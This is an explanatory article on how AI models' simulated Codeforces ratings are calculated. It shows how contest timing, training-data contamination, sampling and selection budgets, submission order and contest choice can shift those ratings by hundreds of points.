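# How far to trust AI Codeforces ratings: contamination, simulated contests and sampling budgets

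## How a model that never entered a contest gets a Codeforces rating

Codeforces is a website that hosts competitive programming contests, where people write short programs to solve algorithmic puzzles against the clock. Each competitor has a rating that changes with their results, as in chess. AI developers also use this rating to measure how well their language models program. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gave the company's new model o1 a rating of 1673, ahead of 89% of human competitors, and its older GPT-4o a rating of 808. By May 2026, reported ratings had passed 3000, the level Codeforces calls Legendary Grandmaster. *Solvita* (2026) reports ratings above 3000 for three versions of a system that has a language model work on a problem in repeated steps, known as an agentic loop.

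All of these ratings come from simulated contests. The developers had the model attempt the problems from past contests, then worked out where its score would have ranked among the human contestants. Developers make many choices in setting up such a simulation, and some of those choices change the rating by hundreds of points.

### The round and its two kinds of rating

A Codeforces round usually lasts two or three hours. Contestants get a set of problems, lettered from A and ordered roughly from easy to hard. They submit each solution to a judge, a server that runs it on hidden tests and accepts or rejects it. During the round, they see results for only some of these tests, called pretests. The full set runs afterwards, so a solution that passed the pretests can still fail.

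Codeforces sorts rounds into divisions by contestants' ratings. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from contest problems, lists the ranges: Division 1 is for people rated 1900 or more, Division 2 for people up to 1900 (sometimes 2100), Division 3 up to 1600 and Division 4 up to 1400. Educational rounds, which have textbook-style problems, are for people rated up to 2100, and combined rounds (Division 1 + 2) are open to everybody.

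Two people who solve the same problems in a Codeforces round can finish far apart, because time and failed submissions also affect the ranking. In an ordinary round, each problem starts with a fixed number of points and loses value as time passes. The Codeforces user raoxj (2024) calculates in *Performance Ratings vs Ratings of Solvable Problems for the Recent GPT Models* that in a three-hour round, a problem is still worth about 80% of its points after 75 minutes, 60% after two and a half hours, and 52% in the last minute. A failed submission loses another 50 points. Educational rounds and some of the easier ones instead rank people by the number of problems solved and count time and failed attempts as a separate penalty.

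A contestant's Codeforces rating is a prediction of how often that person will finish ahead of somebody else. If A has rating R_A and B has rating R_B, then

`P(A finishes ahead of B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))`

Equal ratings give one half. A lead of 400 points gives 10/11, or odds of ten to one.

Problems have ratings too, on the same scale as contestants. Codeforces assigns them after the round, and, as Zheng and colleagues explain, a contestant rated 2100 has a 50% chance of solving a problem rated 2100 during the contest. Contest time therefore affects the rating. As raoxj points out, the same problem may get a higher rating as problem F of a combined round than as problem C of a Division 1 round, because people reach it later and have less time left to write the code. By the same definition, a person rated 2700 fails to solve half of the problems rated 2700 and, according to raoxj,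 usually solves the other half late, for less than 60% of the points.

### Why developers simulate

Rating a model through live contests is slow because they come one at a time and a rating takes a fair number of them to settle. But developers want a rating for each new model by its release day, and often for several versions before then.

Codeforces also restricts AI in its contests. *Rule Restricting the Use of AI* (MikeMirzayanov, 2024), which the site's founder posted on its behalf on 14 September 2024, was unchanged in April 2026. Contestants may have an AI system translate a problem statement, and may use code completion for syntax and small suggestions. They may not give an AI system all or part of the statement, or a summary of it, to get code or a description of the solution, and they may not ask one why the judge rejected their program. The rule covers both registered contestants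 and people who take part in a rated round "out of competition", so a developer cannot get round it by entering a model unranked.

OpenAI published its simulated ratings for o1 on 12 September, two days before the rule appeared, so the rule did not start the practice.

Whether humans follow the rule on AI use also affects models' ratings, because those ratings are based on human standings. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026), a study of how Codeforces users practise, describes the site as unproctored, with no enforced restriction on AI. That is slightly too strong. The site treats matching code as evidence of cheating if the code was not public before the round, and the organisers' 2026 post *Why we won't revoke AhmetKaan ban* defends a ban partly on the ground that the contestant had solved problems at the pace of a very strong grandmaster. But a reply from the organisers' side, under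 the post announcing the rule, concedes that they cannot strictly enforce everything in an online contest. If some contestants had AI help, a model that finishes behind them can get too low a rating, because their ratings understate the quality of what they submitted. The effect fades once those people's ratings catch up, but the standings alone don't show how large it is.

### From old standings to a number

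The fullest public account of the procedure is an appendix to OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), which rates the company's o3 model at 2724.

The developer first chooses the contests. OpenAI used twelve from December 2023 to August 2024, all after o3's training data ends. It calls them Division 1 contests, though eight were combined rounds that open with problems rated 800 or 900. It left out one contest because it included an interactive problem (the program has to exchange messages with the judge), which made grading inconvenient. *Solvita* uses the first twelve rounds held after its models' training cutoff that have published official solutions. These are a mix of Division 2 and combined rounds, with 76 problems. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) covers 51 rounds from January to July 2025.

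Google DeepMind's choice of contests for AlphaCode 2, a competitive programming system it presented in December 2023, raises questions. The researcher Horace He, who posts on Codeforces as Chilli, found the accounts that had submitted the system's solutions. They had gone through the same twelve contests repeatedly. Eleven were Division 2 rounds. The latest contest was from June, although the runs took place in October and November, and the set skipped some rounds in between. Codeforces had declared one of the twelve unrated halfway through, after which many contestants presumably stopped trying. None of this shows that DeepMind picked contests to raise the system's rating, but a simple rule set in advance, such as "the first twelve after the cutoff", would have ruled that out.

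Next the model generates solutions and a judge runs them. OpenAI ran the full set of tests on its own machines and checked its copy of the judge by submitting solutions for the hardest problems to Codeforces. It allowed ten submissions per problem and counted a problem as solved if any of them passed. This is slightly more lenient than a real round, where a contestant sees only the pretest results. OpenAI says that Division 1 pretests are usually strong, and that o3 rarely made many failed submissions before a successful one.

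The developer then adds up the points, subtracts penalties, inserts the total into the final standings and counts the humans above it. What remains is to find the rating at which that place would have been the expected one, which for a single contest is called a performance rating. Write R for the model's unknown rating, R_i for the rating of human number i, and m for the number of humans who finished ahead. Each human's chance of beating the model comes from the formula above. The sum of these chances is the expected number of humans ahead, and the equation sets it equal to the observed number:

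`Σ_i 1 / (1 + 10^((R − R_i)/400)) = m`

Suppose three humans, rated 1600, 2000 and 2400, enter a contest and one of them finishes ahead of the model. If the model's rating R were 2210, the human rated 2400 would have about a 0.75 chance of beating it, the one rated 2000 would have 0.23 and the one rated 1600 would have 0.03. These chances sum to 1.01, which is close enough to one, so the model's rating is about 2210. The result is the same whichever human finished ahead. If two had finished ahead, the rating would be about 1790.

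OpenAI describes the last step as finding the rating that makes the observed rankings most probable, averaging so that contests with many contestants do not dominate. For a single contest, this gives the same equation if you treat each human in the standings as a separate match. (The appendix omits the "1 +" from the denominator of the win formula, which must be a mistake, since two equal players would then each be certain to beat the other.) OpenAI also ran the method on human contestants and found that it recovered their known ratings.

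The calculation has two weaknesses. First, the matches are not independent. One mistake on problem B can drop a model behind hundreds of people at once, so a field of thousands gives a much less precise estimate than thousands of independent games would. Second, the rating becomes very sensitive to rank when the model is far stronger than the field. Suppose 10,000 humans, all rated 1500, enter a Division 2 round. A model that finishes third gets a rating of about 2980, and one that finishes second gets about 3100, so a single place changes the rating by 120 points. If the model finishes first, the equation has no finite solution. Averaging over many contests helps, but ratings around 3000 that rest partly on Division 2 rounds, as *Solvita*'s do, depend heavily on a few places at the top of the table.

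### Inventing the clock

The points a human earns in a contest depend on when they submit. A model that attempts the problems months later has no contest submission time, so the developer has to assign one.

DeepMind had AlphaCode 2 submit at even intervals, as if it worked through the problem set in order, with problem A at the start, B perhaps fifteen minutes in, and C after half an hour. Chilli, working outside DeepMind, reconstructed the rating using that assumption. For one complete run, Chilli noted which problems the system had solved and after how many failures, computed the penalty, and used each contest's standings to find the rating for that result. In contest 1837, three solved problems and a penalty of 118 corresponded to a rating of 1104. Over eleven contests, the average rating was 1630, and the system solved 43% of the problems.

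Chilli also computed a rating that assumes every solution arrives the moment the contest opens, arguing that a machine's speed is in some sense a fair advantage over humans. The post includes only the first average and leaves the second to a datasheet. In one example from the post, Codeforces Round 880, AlphaCode 2's result was worth 2196, while people rated as low as 1640 had solved the same problems. The difference of more than 500 points of performance rating came from the time taken and the failed attempts.

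When OpenAI first described its own simulations, in September 2024, it mentioned the ten submissions and said that the evaluation closely matched competition rules, but it did not mention time. So when the company announced a rating of 2727 for o3 that December, readers could not tell what the rating meant, and raoxj tried to work out how little a model might have to solve to get it.

The analysis takes the eight most recent rounds open to Division 1 contestants and finds, in each, the score of the human whose performance rating came closest to 2727. It then works out how many problems a model would need to solve to match that score, assuming it solves them in order of difficulty, on the first attempt and within the first minute, so that it loses no points. In Codeforces Round 990 (Div. 1), the target was 2492 points. Solving A and B would fall short of that and solving A, B and C would exceed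 it, so raoxj expresses the requirement as solving A and B with an 82.8% chance of also solving C. The figures fit a round in which A and B are worth 1250 points together and C is worth 1500, since 1250 + 0.828 × 1500 = 2492. Problem B is rated 1600 and problem C 2100, so such a model could reach a 2727 performance without solving any problem rated above 2100.

| Round | Points needed | Deciding problem | Its rating | Chance needed | Chance needed with one failed submission per problem |
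|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Round 28 (Div. 1 + 2) | 5984 | F | none yet | 61.7% | 76.7% |
| Round 990 (Div. 1) | 2492 | C | 2100 | 82.8% | 92.8% |
| Round 989 (Div. 1 + 2) | 7252 | F1 | 2500 | 50.1% | 65.1% |
| CodeTON Round 9 (Div. 1 + 2) | 7973 | E | 2200 | 71.7% | 82.7% |
| Round 985 (Div. 1 + 2) | 9801 | F | 2500 | 43.3% | 53.3% |
| Global Round 27 (Div. 1 + 2) | 5917 | F | 2500 | 29.6% | 43% |
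| Round 980 (Div. 1) | 2532 | C | 2400 | 68.6% | 78.8% |
| Round 975 (Div. 1) | 3120 | D | 2200 | 74.7% | 88% |

In the seven rounds whose problems already had ratings, the deciding problem is rated between 2100 and 2500. The last column repeats the calculation for a model that fails once on every problem. The chances rise but the deciding problems stay the same, so raoxj concludes that the model's advantage comes from its speed. The percentages can also be read as shares of the deciding problem's points. If the model solves the earlier problems instantly but needs longer for the deciding one, it has to secure 82.8% of that problem's points, which still leaves it a good while to work on it.

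raoxj acknowledges that the assumptions are generous and calls even this level of performance extremely impressive. The calculation shows only what would have been enough. OpenAI's problem-by-problem results, published two months later, show what o3 did. With up to ten submissions per problem, picked from more than a thousand samples, o3 solved eleven problems rated 2700 or higher in the twelve contests, including one rated 3400, though it failed on a problem rated 2000. So o3 was not the fast solver of middling problems that raoxj had worried about, but the warning still applies to any rating whose developer says nothing about time.

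In February 2025, OpenAI also described how it accounted for solving time. It acknowledged that models have an innate advantage because they can work on all the problems at once, and said it had chosen to reduce that advantage. For each problem that o3 solved, OpenAI found the humans who had solved it in the real contest with the same number of failed attempts, and gave o3 their median score. If three people solved a problem on the first attempt and earned 900, 800 and 600 points, a model that also solved it on the first attempt would get 800.

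Giving a model the median solver's score is rather strict on the easy problems of a combined round, because the median solver of problem A is an ordinary contestant, much slower than somebody rated 2700. It may be lenient on the hardest problems. The few people who solved G need not be the same few who solved H, and some of them will have skipped other problems to get there. A model that solves both therefore receives two median scores that perhaps no human could have combined in one sitting. OpenAI does not discuss this, and measuring how much it matters would require checking the standings.

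OpenAI says o3's rating would have been higher than the published one if it had been calculated using the model's real speed. This assumes a very large cluster of processors that runs all the candidate solutions in parallel, so the whole attempt takes little longer than the slowest candidate. With fewer processors, the model would submit later. OpenAI doesn't say what the higher rating would be.

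Zheng and colleagues write that some technical reports assume infinite typing speed, which gives a model a "free boost" of 200 to 300 points. This is a passing estimate, and it suits ratings computed with instant submission or with a timing method that the developer has not described. Subtracting it from o3's 2724 would be wrong because that rating is based on the human medians.

Their own benchmark compares which problems a model solved with the problem ratings, without using the contest standings. The model's speed doesn't affect the result, but human speed still does, because a problem's rating reflects how many people solved it before time ran out. A model with no time limit gets full credit for a problem that most contestants found hard mainly because they reached it with twenty minutes left.

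## Checking whether the model had seen the problems

Human contestants first see a problem when the round opens, but a model in a simulated contest attempts it months later, when the statement, many accepted solutions and the editorial (the organisers' explanation of the intended method) are all online. Contamination occurs when some of this material was in the model's training data, or the model can look it up during the test, so that it may get credit for a problem it partly remembered or found online.

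One memorized problem can change a model's result a great deal. In Codeforces Round 990 (Div. 1), a model that immediately solved A and B but nothing else would have scored 1250 points. If it had also memorized the solution to C, it would have scored 2750, more than the 2492 needed for a performance rating of about 2727.

### How a problem reaches the model

Contamination inflates a rating mainly when the training data includes solutions or editorials, since the test gives the model the problem statement anyway. *Idea First, Code Later* (2026) gave 19 models expert-written editorials for 83 problems in the style of the ICPC, the main university contest. With the editorials, the models solved far more problems and their simulated contest ranks improved a lot. This gain is roughly an upper limit on the effect of contamination, because a model will remember an editorial it saw once in training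 less well than one in its prompt. Contamination on hard problems raises the rating most, because the model would have solved the easy ones anyway.

Developers also deliberately train models on old contest problems. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a training set of 22,000 problems. For the smaller of the paper's two models, the set included 1.2 million worked solutions generated by another model. The developers removed the evaluation problems and their duplicates. A rating for such a model depends on how well that filter worked.

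Filters mostly look for matching text, so they can miss the same problem written in different words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for such near-copies in the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish that data. They counted a training item as a near-copy if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test problem. They searched all the data from the later stages of training and a 1% sample of the rest. They then had another language model judge the closest matches to each Codeforces problem, and 76% of the problems had at least one near-copy among the top 100. The filters that Anthropic, OpenAI and Olmo's developers have described would each have removed less than 7% of the pairs of problem and near-copy.

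Spiesberger and colleagues call the 76% a lower bound because searching beyond the top 100 matches would very likely find more near-copies. But the figure could also be too high. In a manual check, the judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that were not near-copies. If errors were independent, even a 1% error rate over 100 candidates per problem would give 63% of the problems at least one false match (1 − 0.99^100 = 0.63). A stronger model rechecked the accepted pairs, which will have removed some of these errors.

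The study did not measure how near-copies affect Codeforces results. Its closest experiment used MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Extra training on near-copies of half the exercises raised accuracy by 8.7 percentage points on that half and 7.2 on the other half. Accuracy on a different set of Python exercises also rose, from 55% to 67%, so at least some of the gain looks like ordinary learning.

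Near-copies of a test problem that are older than the contest are a weak reason to discount a model's rating. Humans also practise on old problems, and a model that has learned a trick from one can use it again in later contests. But a leaked copy of the test problem, or a rewrite of it published after the contest, raises the simulated rating without helping the model in future rounds.

Remembering a problem can also hurt a model's performance. *The Imitation Game* (2026) reports that on tasks made from Codeforces problems rated above 2000, a model did better when a new narrative disguised the original. The paper attributes this to the model trying to recall the source problem or reconstruct its code when there is no disguise.

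Web search during the test is a separate danger, because a model with a browser can find the editorial for last week's contest whatever its training cutoff. Zheng and colleagues ran the models for LiveCodeBench Pro without tools, which protects their ratings from this. As a further precaution, they save each problem as it appears in the contest, before anybody has published a solution, but that alone would not stop a model from searching for the answer a month later.

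### The early tests on GPT-4

In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, Horace He tried it on some of the easiest problems on Codeforces. It solved all ten from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. GPT-4's training cutoff was September 2021. Twenty problems are a small sample, but if age made no difference, all ten successes would fall on the old problems only about once in 185,000 tries. Another evaluation that year found the same sharp drop on Codeforces problems from after September 2021, across all difficulty levels and problem types.

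He's post was one starting point for *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*, in which Roberts, Thakur and colleagues treated the cutoff as a natural experiment. If GPT-4 had memorised problems, it should do better on those that people had copied more often, but only among problems from before the cutoff. They used Codeforces problems from 2010 to 2023 and problems from 2001 to 2023 on Project Euler, a site with mathematical puzzles that usually require a program. They counted how often each problem's title or number appeared in public code repositories on GitHub, then fitted a regression that also allowed for the problem's difficulty.

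On Codeforces, the outcome was the share of test cases the model's program passed. Before the cutoff, an increase of one unit in the logarithm of the GitHub count raised GPT-4's odds of passing a test case by 4.5%. After the cutoff, the count had no significant effect. On Project Euler, the increase in odds before the cutoff was 47.8%, and none of the models solved any of the 73 later problems. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, the increases before the cutoff were smaller, at 2.5% on Codeforces and 27.7% on Project Euler.

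This is better evidence that GPT-4 had seen the problems than a drop in its results alone. Harder problems after September 2021 would have lowered its results, but they would not obviously have removed the link between those results and the GitHub count. However, newer problems have had less time to be copied, which makes an effect harder to detect. The researchers also found no significant change in the difficulty or topics of the problems after the cutoff, though they admit that some other factor could be responsible.

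The result is weak evidence about rating points, because the effect on Codeforces is small and passing more test cases does not help a contestant who still fails one of them. Another of the study's probes also fits poorly with simple memorisation, because the models were no better at giving a problem's title from its number when GitHub held more copies of the problem.

### Comparing models with different cutoffs

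*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses training cutoffs to avoid contamination as well as to detect it. It collects 511 problems from contests held between May 2023 and May 2024 on the contest sites Codeforces and AtCoder and the interview-practice site LeetCode, and records the date of each contest. It scores a model only on problems published after the model's training cutoff, or after its release if the developer gives no cutoff. Each model generates ten samples per problem, and the reported score is pass@1, the chance that a single sample solves the problem.

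Because the models have different cutoffs, the same data can show whether the problems became harder. If they had, all of the models' scores should have fallen together. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter coding model did far worse on LeetCode problems published after August 2023, shortly before the model's release. Its base version fell from about 60% on the May problems to about 0% on those from September. GPT-4o's results dropped in November 2023, its stated cutoff. Codestral, a coding model from Mistral, went from 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 to 28.3% on later ones. GPT-4-Turbo and the Claude 3 models showed no drastic change over the same months.

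That makes a strong case for contamination on LeetCode. Results on AtCoder stayed fairly stable. Codeforces supplied only nine of the 511 problems, all from Division 3 and 4 rounds and none rated above 1300. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026) cites LiveCodeBench as showing that models' results on old Codeforces problems are inflated, but nine easy problems cannot show that. The paper is more careful about its own experiment, in which GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted problems from before their cutoffs. It acknowledges that the results mix recall with reasoning, and it concentrates on the failures. That is reasonable, because a failure is still informative when the model may have seen the problem.

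A model may have seen the problems even if its scores don't drop at its cutoff. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o4-mini rewrite 400 LiveCodeBench problems so that the same algorithms still solved them. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done worse on the later problems in their original wording, but the drop was no longer clear after the rewriting. If the later problems had needed harder algorithms, the drop should have remained. The most likely explanation is that the models had recognised the original wording, although rewriting may also have made some problems easier or harder to understand. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a drop depends so heavily on wording that it needs support from other tests.

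*InteractBench* (2026), a benchmark of interactive problems, found no sudden drop in success rate for six recent model configurations, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. But its method would hide one, because for each year it plots the average success rate on all problems from that year onwards. If a model solved 80% of the problems from each of three years and 40% from each of the two years after its cutoff, with equal numbers of problems per year, the plotted values would be 64%, 60%, 53%, 40% and 40%, which looks like a gradual decline.

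### What dating and searching can miss

Dating works only while some problems are newer than the model's training data. The newest LiveCodeBench set has over 1,000 problems, but none from after 2025. According to *LiveCodeBench* (2026), by the model evaluation company Vals AI, the best model as of 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1, solved 90.5% of them, and the top 32 models were within five percentage points of each other. Vals AI has archived the benchmark and no longer runs new models on it. High scores no longer distinguish between strong models, and none of the problems are newer than the training data of a model trained on data from 2026.

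A training cutoff also doesn't guarantee that a model saw no later data. Roberts and colleagues note that OpenAI has said GPT-4's training included a small amount of data from after its cutoff.

According to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, OpenAI tested o3 only on contests held after the cutoff for both its initial training and its later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed. It then searched the training data for texts similar in meaning to the test problems by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. OpenAI calls this search a "redundant additional check", which is fair if the cutoff is right.

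The search alone would be weaker evidence. When Spiesberger and colleagues used embeddings to look for copies of Codeforces problems, the closest match was a near-copy for only 28% of the problems, but 76% had a near-copy among the closest 100 matches. Checking only the closest match would therefore have missed more than 60% of the affected problems. OpenAI does not say how many matches it examined or how similar a text had to be to count. A search based on problem statements can also miss solutions posted as code without the problem statement, a difficulty that Roberts and colleagues raise for contamination checks in general.

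During training, OpenAI also tracked o3's progress on a separate set of mostly Division 2 problems, and it built the Division 1 test set only once those results were very strong. This was a precaution against tuning the model to the test problems by repeatedly checking it against them, which can happen even if the model never trains on them.

### Ratings that fell on the newest rounds

Contamination makes a model look worse on new problems than on old ones, but a change in the problems can have the same effect. Zheng and colleagues followed OpenAI's o4-mini-high and o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro through recent contests, and all three ratings fell sharply. The rating of o4-mini-high fell from a peak above 2300 to around 1900, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost nearly 600 points and ended around 1400.

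Contamination alone is a poor explanation for this drop. The training cutoffs were September 2023 for o3-mini, May 2024 for o4-mini-high and January 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so if leaked problems were the cause, the models' performance should have dropped at three different times. If all three models do worse in the same recent contests, the problems have probably changed.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that problem setters had begun to target the weaknesses of AI models to make cheating with AI less useful. This would lower a model's rating on LiveCodeBench Pro, which is calculated from problem ratings. A problem that people find easy but models tend to fail gets a low rating, and failing a low-rated problem lowers the model's rating a lot. Zheng and colleagues also mention ordinary changes in contest style, but they test neither explanation. If either is right, a rating from older contests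 overstates how well the model would do in new ones, even without contamination.

Cheating could also lower the models' ratings even if problem setters don't respond to it. If enough contestants submit solutions written by AI, more people solve the problems that models are good at. Those problems then get lower ratings, so solving them counts for less in a model's rating.

Some of the fall may be noise. The contests in OpenAI's test set had only six to ten problems each, so two or three failures can greatly change a model's result in one round. Zheng and colleagues point out that humans seldom drop this far. But a human's official rating moves only part of the way towards each new result, so the comparison is unfair if they calculated the models' ratings from scratch for each contest.

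## Counting the samples and submissions behind a rating

o3 generated 1,162 samples for each of the 102 problems behind its rating of 2724, or about 118,500 programs in total. At most 387 of these counted as submissions under OpenAI's limit of ten per problem. Only 24 failed submissions lowered the model's score, because Codeforces ignores failures on problems that a contestant never solves. A developer could truthfully describe this test as ten attempts per problem or as more than a thousand.

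### AlphaCode's ten submissions

OpenAI took the ten-submission rule from AlphaCode, the predecessor of Google DeepMind's AlphaCode 2. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes a system that generated up to a million programs per problem, nearly all of them wrong. It discarded the programs that failed the example tests in the problem statement, about 99% of the total. That could still leave thousands, many of them equivalent. A second model generated extra inputs, and AlphaCode grouped the programs that gave the same outputs. It then submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest. This worked best, probably because correct programs give the same outputs while wrong ones fail in many different ways.

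The developers set the limit of ten to imitate the penalty for failed submissions and stop the system from using the hidden tests to search for a solution. Codeforces allows more. In ten contests from December 2021, AlphaCode made 2.4 submissions per solved problem and finished behind 54.3% of contestants on average, for an estimated rating of 1238. Without the limit, it made 28.8 submissions per solved problem and finished behind 48.8%, even though it still lost points for failed submissions.

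Drawing more samples also raised the solve rate. On a separate set of 117 problems, the best version solved 21% with 1,000 samples per problem and 34% with a million, with ten submissions per problem in both cases. The paper calls this measure 10@k, for ten submissions chosen from k samples. Extra samples did not help when the system picked its ten submissions at random instead of using the example tests. No method of choosing can score higher than pass@k, the solve rate when the system submits all k samples.

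### What selection added for o1-ioi

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* shows how much a rating can rise when a system selects which of its programs to submit. OpenAI trained its o1 model further on programming to produce o1-ioi for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for secondary school students. The extra training raised the simulated Codeforces rating from 1673 to 1807. Discarding every solution that failed the public tests raised it to 2092, and using the full selection method raised it to 2214. That method grouped programs by their outputs, as AlphaCode had done, and used a scoring function that OpenAI had trained to recognise good solutions.

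Selection added 407 points, and the extra training added 134. Most of the gain from selection came from the public tests, which a careful human contestant would also run before submitting.

At the IOI, o1-ioi had ten hours for six problems and could make 50 submissions per problem, like the human contestants. It scored 213 out of 600 points, placing it in the 49th percentile. Fifty submissions chosen at random for each problem would have scored 156 on average. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362, just above the gold medal threshold of about 360.

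The IOI gives contestants their best result on each part of a problem, so a model allowed 10,000 submissions can rely on the judge to find its best programs. The programs needed for a gold medal were among o1-ioi's samples, but it could not pick them out. OpenAI's o3 later scored 396 on the same problems with 50 submissions. From 1,024 samples per problem, OpenAI simply submitted the ones on which the model had spent the most computation.

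### The 1,162 samples behind o3's rating

o3's Codeforces rating depends on selection, although OpenAI presents the model as no longer needing selection strategies designed by people. A learned scoring function ranked the 1,162 samples for each problem. For every problem, the paper lists the number of correct samples, the chance that ten random submissions would include a correct one, and the result with ranking.

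Problem 1975D, rated 1700, had nine correct samples. Write C(n, 10) for the number of ways to choose ten items from n. The chance that ten random submissions include at least one correct program is

`1 − C(1153, 10) / C(1162, 10) ≈ 0.08`

With ranking, o3 solved the problem after three failures. On 1916E, rated 2300, only six samples were correct, but one of them was ranked first. A randomly chosen sample had about a 1 in 194 chance of being correct. On 2002F1, rated 2600, ranking helped less, and o3 solved the problem only after eight failures.

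Ranking did not always select a correct program. Problem 1943B, rated 2000, had only one correct sample, which was not among the ten submissions. This miss is unsurprising, since ten random picks would have included that sample less than 1% of the time. The miss on 2002F2, rated 2800, is more surprising because seven samples were correct, one more than on 1916E.

The total result across all 102 problems depends a lot on how the submissions are chosen. The figures for random samples are expected values.

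| What o3 submits for each problem | Problems solved, out of 102 |
|---|---|
| One random sample | 46 |
| Ten random samples | 62 |
| The top-ranked sample | 62 |
| The ten top-ranked samples, as in the published rating | 73 |
| All 1,162 samples | 79 |

The top-ranked sample alone did as well as ten random ones. Ranking all ten submissions added another 11 problems, almost one per contest, and most of the gain came on problems rated above 2000. OpenAI does not say what o3's rating would have been without ranking.

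There is a good case for treating selection as part of the system's ability. Human contestants also reject ideas and test their programs before submitting, and nobody counts the rejected ideas. The ranking of samples doesn't use the hidden tests. o3 also does some selection within a single sample, often writing a slow, simple program to check the answers of a faster one. On this view, 2724 is a fair rating for the model and its scoring function together, running on a lot of hardware.

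But somebody who asks a model for a program normally gets one sample. With one sample, o3 would solve about 46 of these problems instead of 73. Ten samples would be less useful to this person than to a contestant, who can use the Codeforces judge to check which one is correct. The single-sample result is therefore a better guide to what a user will get, while the published rating better reflects what a developer can achieve with plenty of computing power. Readers can work out both from OpenAI's figures, but they couldn't from a rating with only a note about ten submissions.

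Some developers now submit samples without ranking them first. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports a rating of 3206 from 14 contests with 114 problems. The model generated 32 samples per problem, and DeepSeek picked ten at random as submissions, so only the judge's verdicts separated correct samples from incorrect ones.

Even then, the number of samples does not show how much computation went into each. The same DeepSeek model was rated 2919 at a lower reasoning-effort setting, which limits how much it reasons. That is a difference of 287 points with the same number of samples and submissions.

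### The order of the submissions

The order in which a developer submits samples affects the score, but samples have no natural order unless the system ranks them. If only one of nine samples is correct, submitting it first brings no penalty, but if the developer submits it last, the score drops by 400 points in an ordinary round because of the eight failures before it.

In *When Elo Lies*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured how much the order of submissions can change a rating. (Elo is the chess rating system that Codeforces adapted.) They tested five models on eight contests, two from each division, with three, six or nine solutions per problem. For each contest, they compared ratings under the best order (a correct solution first) and the worst (all the failures first). The largest difference was 394 points, for Alibaba's Qwen3 235B in a Division 2 round.

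That is the most extreme contest for the most affected model. For DeepSeek v3.1, the average difference was only 17 to 70 points, and it grew with the number of solutions. A developer who submits solutions in random order will also get a rating between the two extremes, so the typical error is smaller still.

Averaging over all possible orders solves the problem. If k of N submissions are correct, the expected number of failures before the first success is

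`(N − k) / (k + 1)`

NVIDIA used this formula for its Nemotron-Cascade models, with eight submissions per problem. If one of the eight is correct, the expected number of failures is 3.5, for a penalty of 175 points. If four are correct, it is 0.8, for a penalty of 40. *DeepSeek-V4* averages the rating over every possible choice and order of the ten submissions, and scores each solved problem by OpenAI's method of human medians.

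### Differences between runs and between contests

A model can also solve different problems each time it takes the same test. Zheng, Dong and colleagues ran their five models three times on eight contests, with three solutions per problem in the worst order. MiniMax-M2's average rating fell from 1832 in the first run to 1483 in the third, while Kimi K2's stayed between 1919 and 1948.

A few problems can cause most of such a difference. In one Division 1 contest, DeepSeek v3.1 solved a single problem in one run and none in another, which changed its rating for that contest by 1,348 points. In an average over eight contests, that one problem changes the rating by almost 170 points. A test with more contests or more samples would give a steadier rating, so 349 points is not the error in every published rating.

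A model's rating can vary widely from contest to contest. Over 51 rounds, NVIDIA's 14-billion-parameter Nemotron-Cascade model had ratings from 938 to 2673, with both extremes in Division 1. It solved no problems in its worst round and only two in its best, which was enough for 135th place among 956 contestants. NVIDIA found that the model was good at problems that standard techniques could solve, but could get stuck on much easier ones that needed an original idea.

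The standard deviation of these ratings is about 350 points. If the contests are independent, the standard error is about 50 points for an average over 51 contests and about 100 for an average over 12. Other models' ratings may vary more or less than this, but if two models are rated on different sets of a dozen contests, a gap of 100 points could easily be due to chance. Testing both on the same contests makes the comparison more precise, because an unusually difficult round will tend to lower both ratings.

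### The choice of division

The largest rating difference in *When Elo Lies* is 1,122 points, between DeepSeek v3.1's rating of 2070 in Division 2 and its rating of 948 in Division 4. Each rating is an average over just two contests.

Some of the differences between divisions come from the calculation. MiniMax-M2 and Kimi K2 were rated 2054 and 2388.5 in Division 1, but both got exactly 1500.5 in Division 4. Similarly, NVIDIA's larger model ranked 22nd out of 24,379 in Codeforces Round 1013 (Div. 3) and its smaller one ranked 852nd, yet both were rated 1715. The rating equation gives different places in the same contest different ratings, so the calculation must have hit an upper limit. A model that reaches this limit, which in NVIDIA's results is about 100 points above the highest rating the division admits, is too strong for the division to measure.

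DeepSeek v3.1's 948 is far below the upper limit, so the limit doesn't explain it. The result is odd because Division 4 has the easiest problems, and Zheng, Dong and colleagues do not explain why it happened. Faulty tests are one possibility. The researchers could not get the official hidden tests, so they had language models write test inputs, for a total of 13,691 tests on 260 problems. For problems with several valid answers, a model also wrote the program that checked them, and a mistake in that program could reject a correct solution.

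*When Elo Lies* itself warns of the opposite error, where incomplete tests accept a wrong program. AlphaCode's developers found that 62% of the accepted programs they checked were wrong when each problem had about 12 tests, but only 4% were wrong with about 200. The benchmark for *When Elo Lies* has about 53 tests per problem, so the paper's exact figures deserve less trust than its general finding that the choice of division matters.

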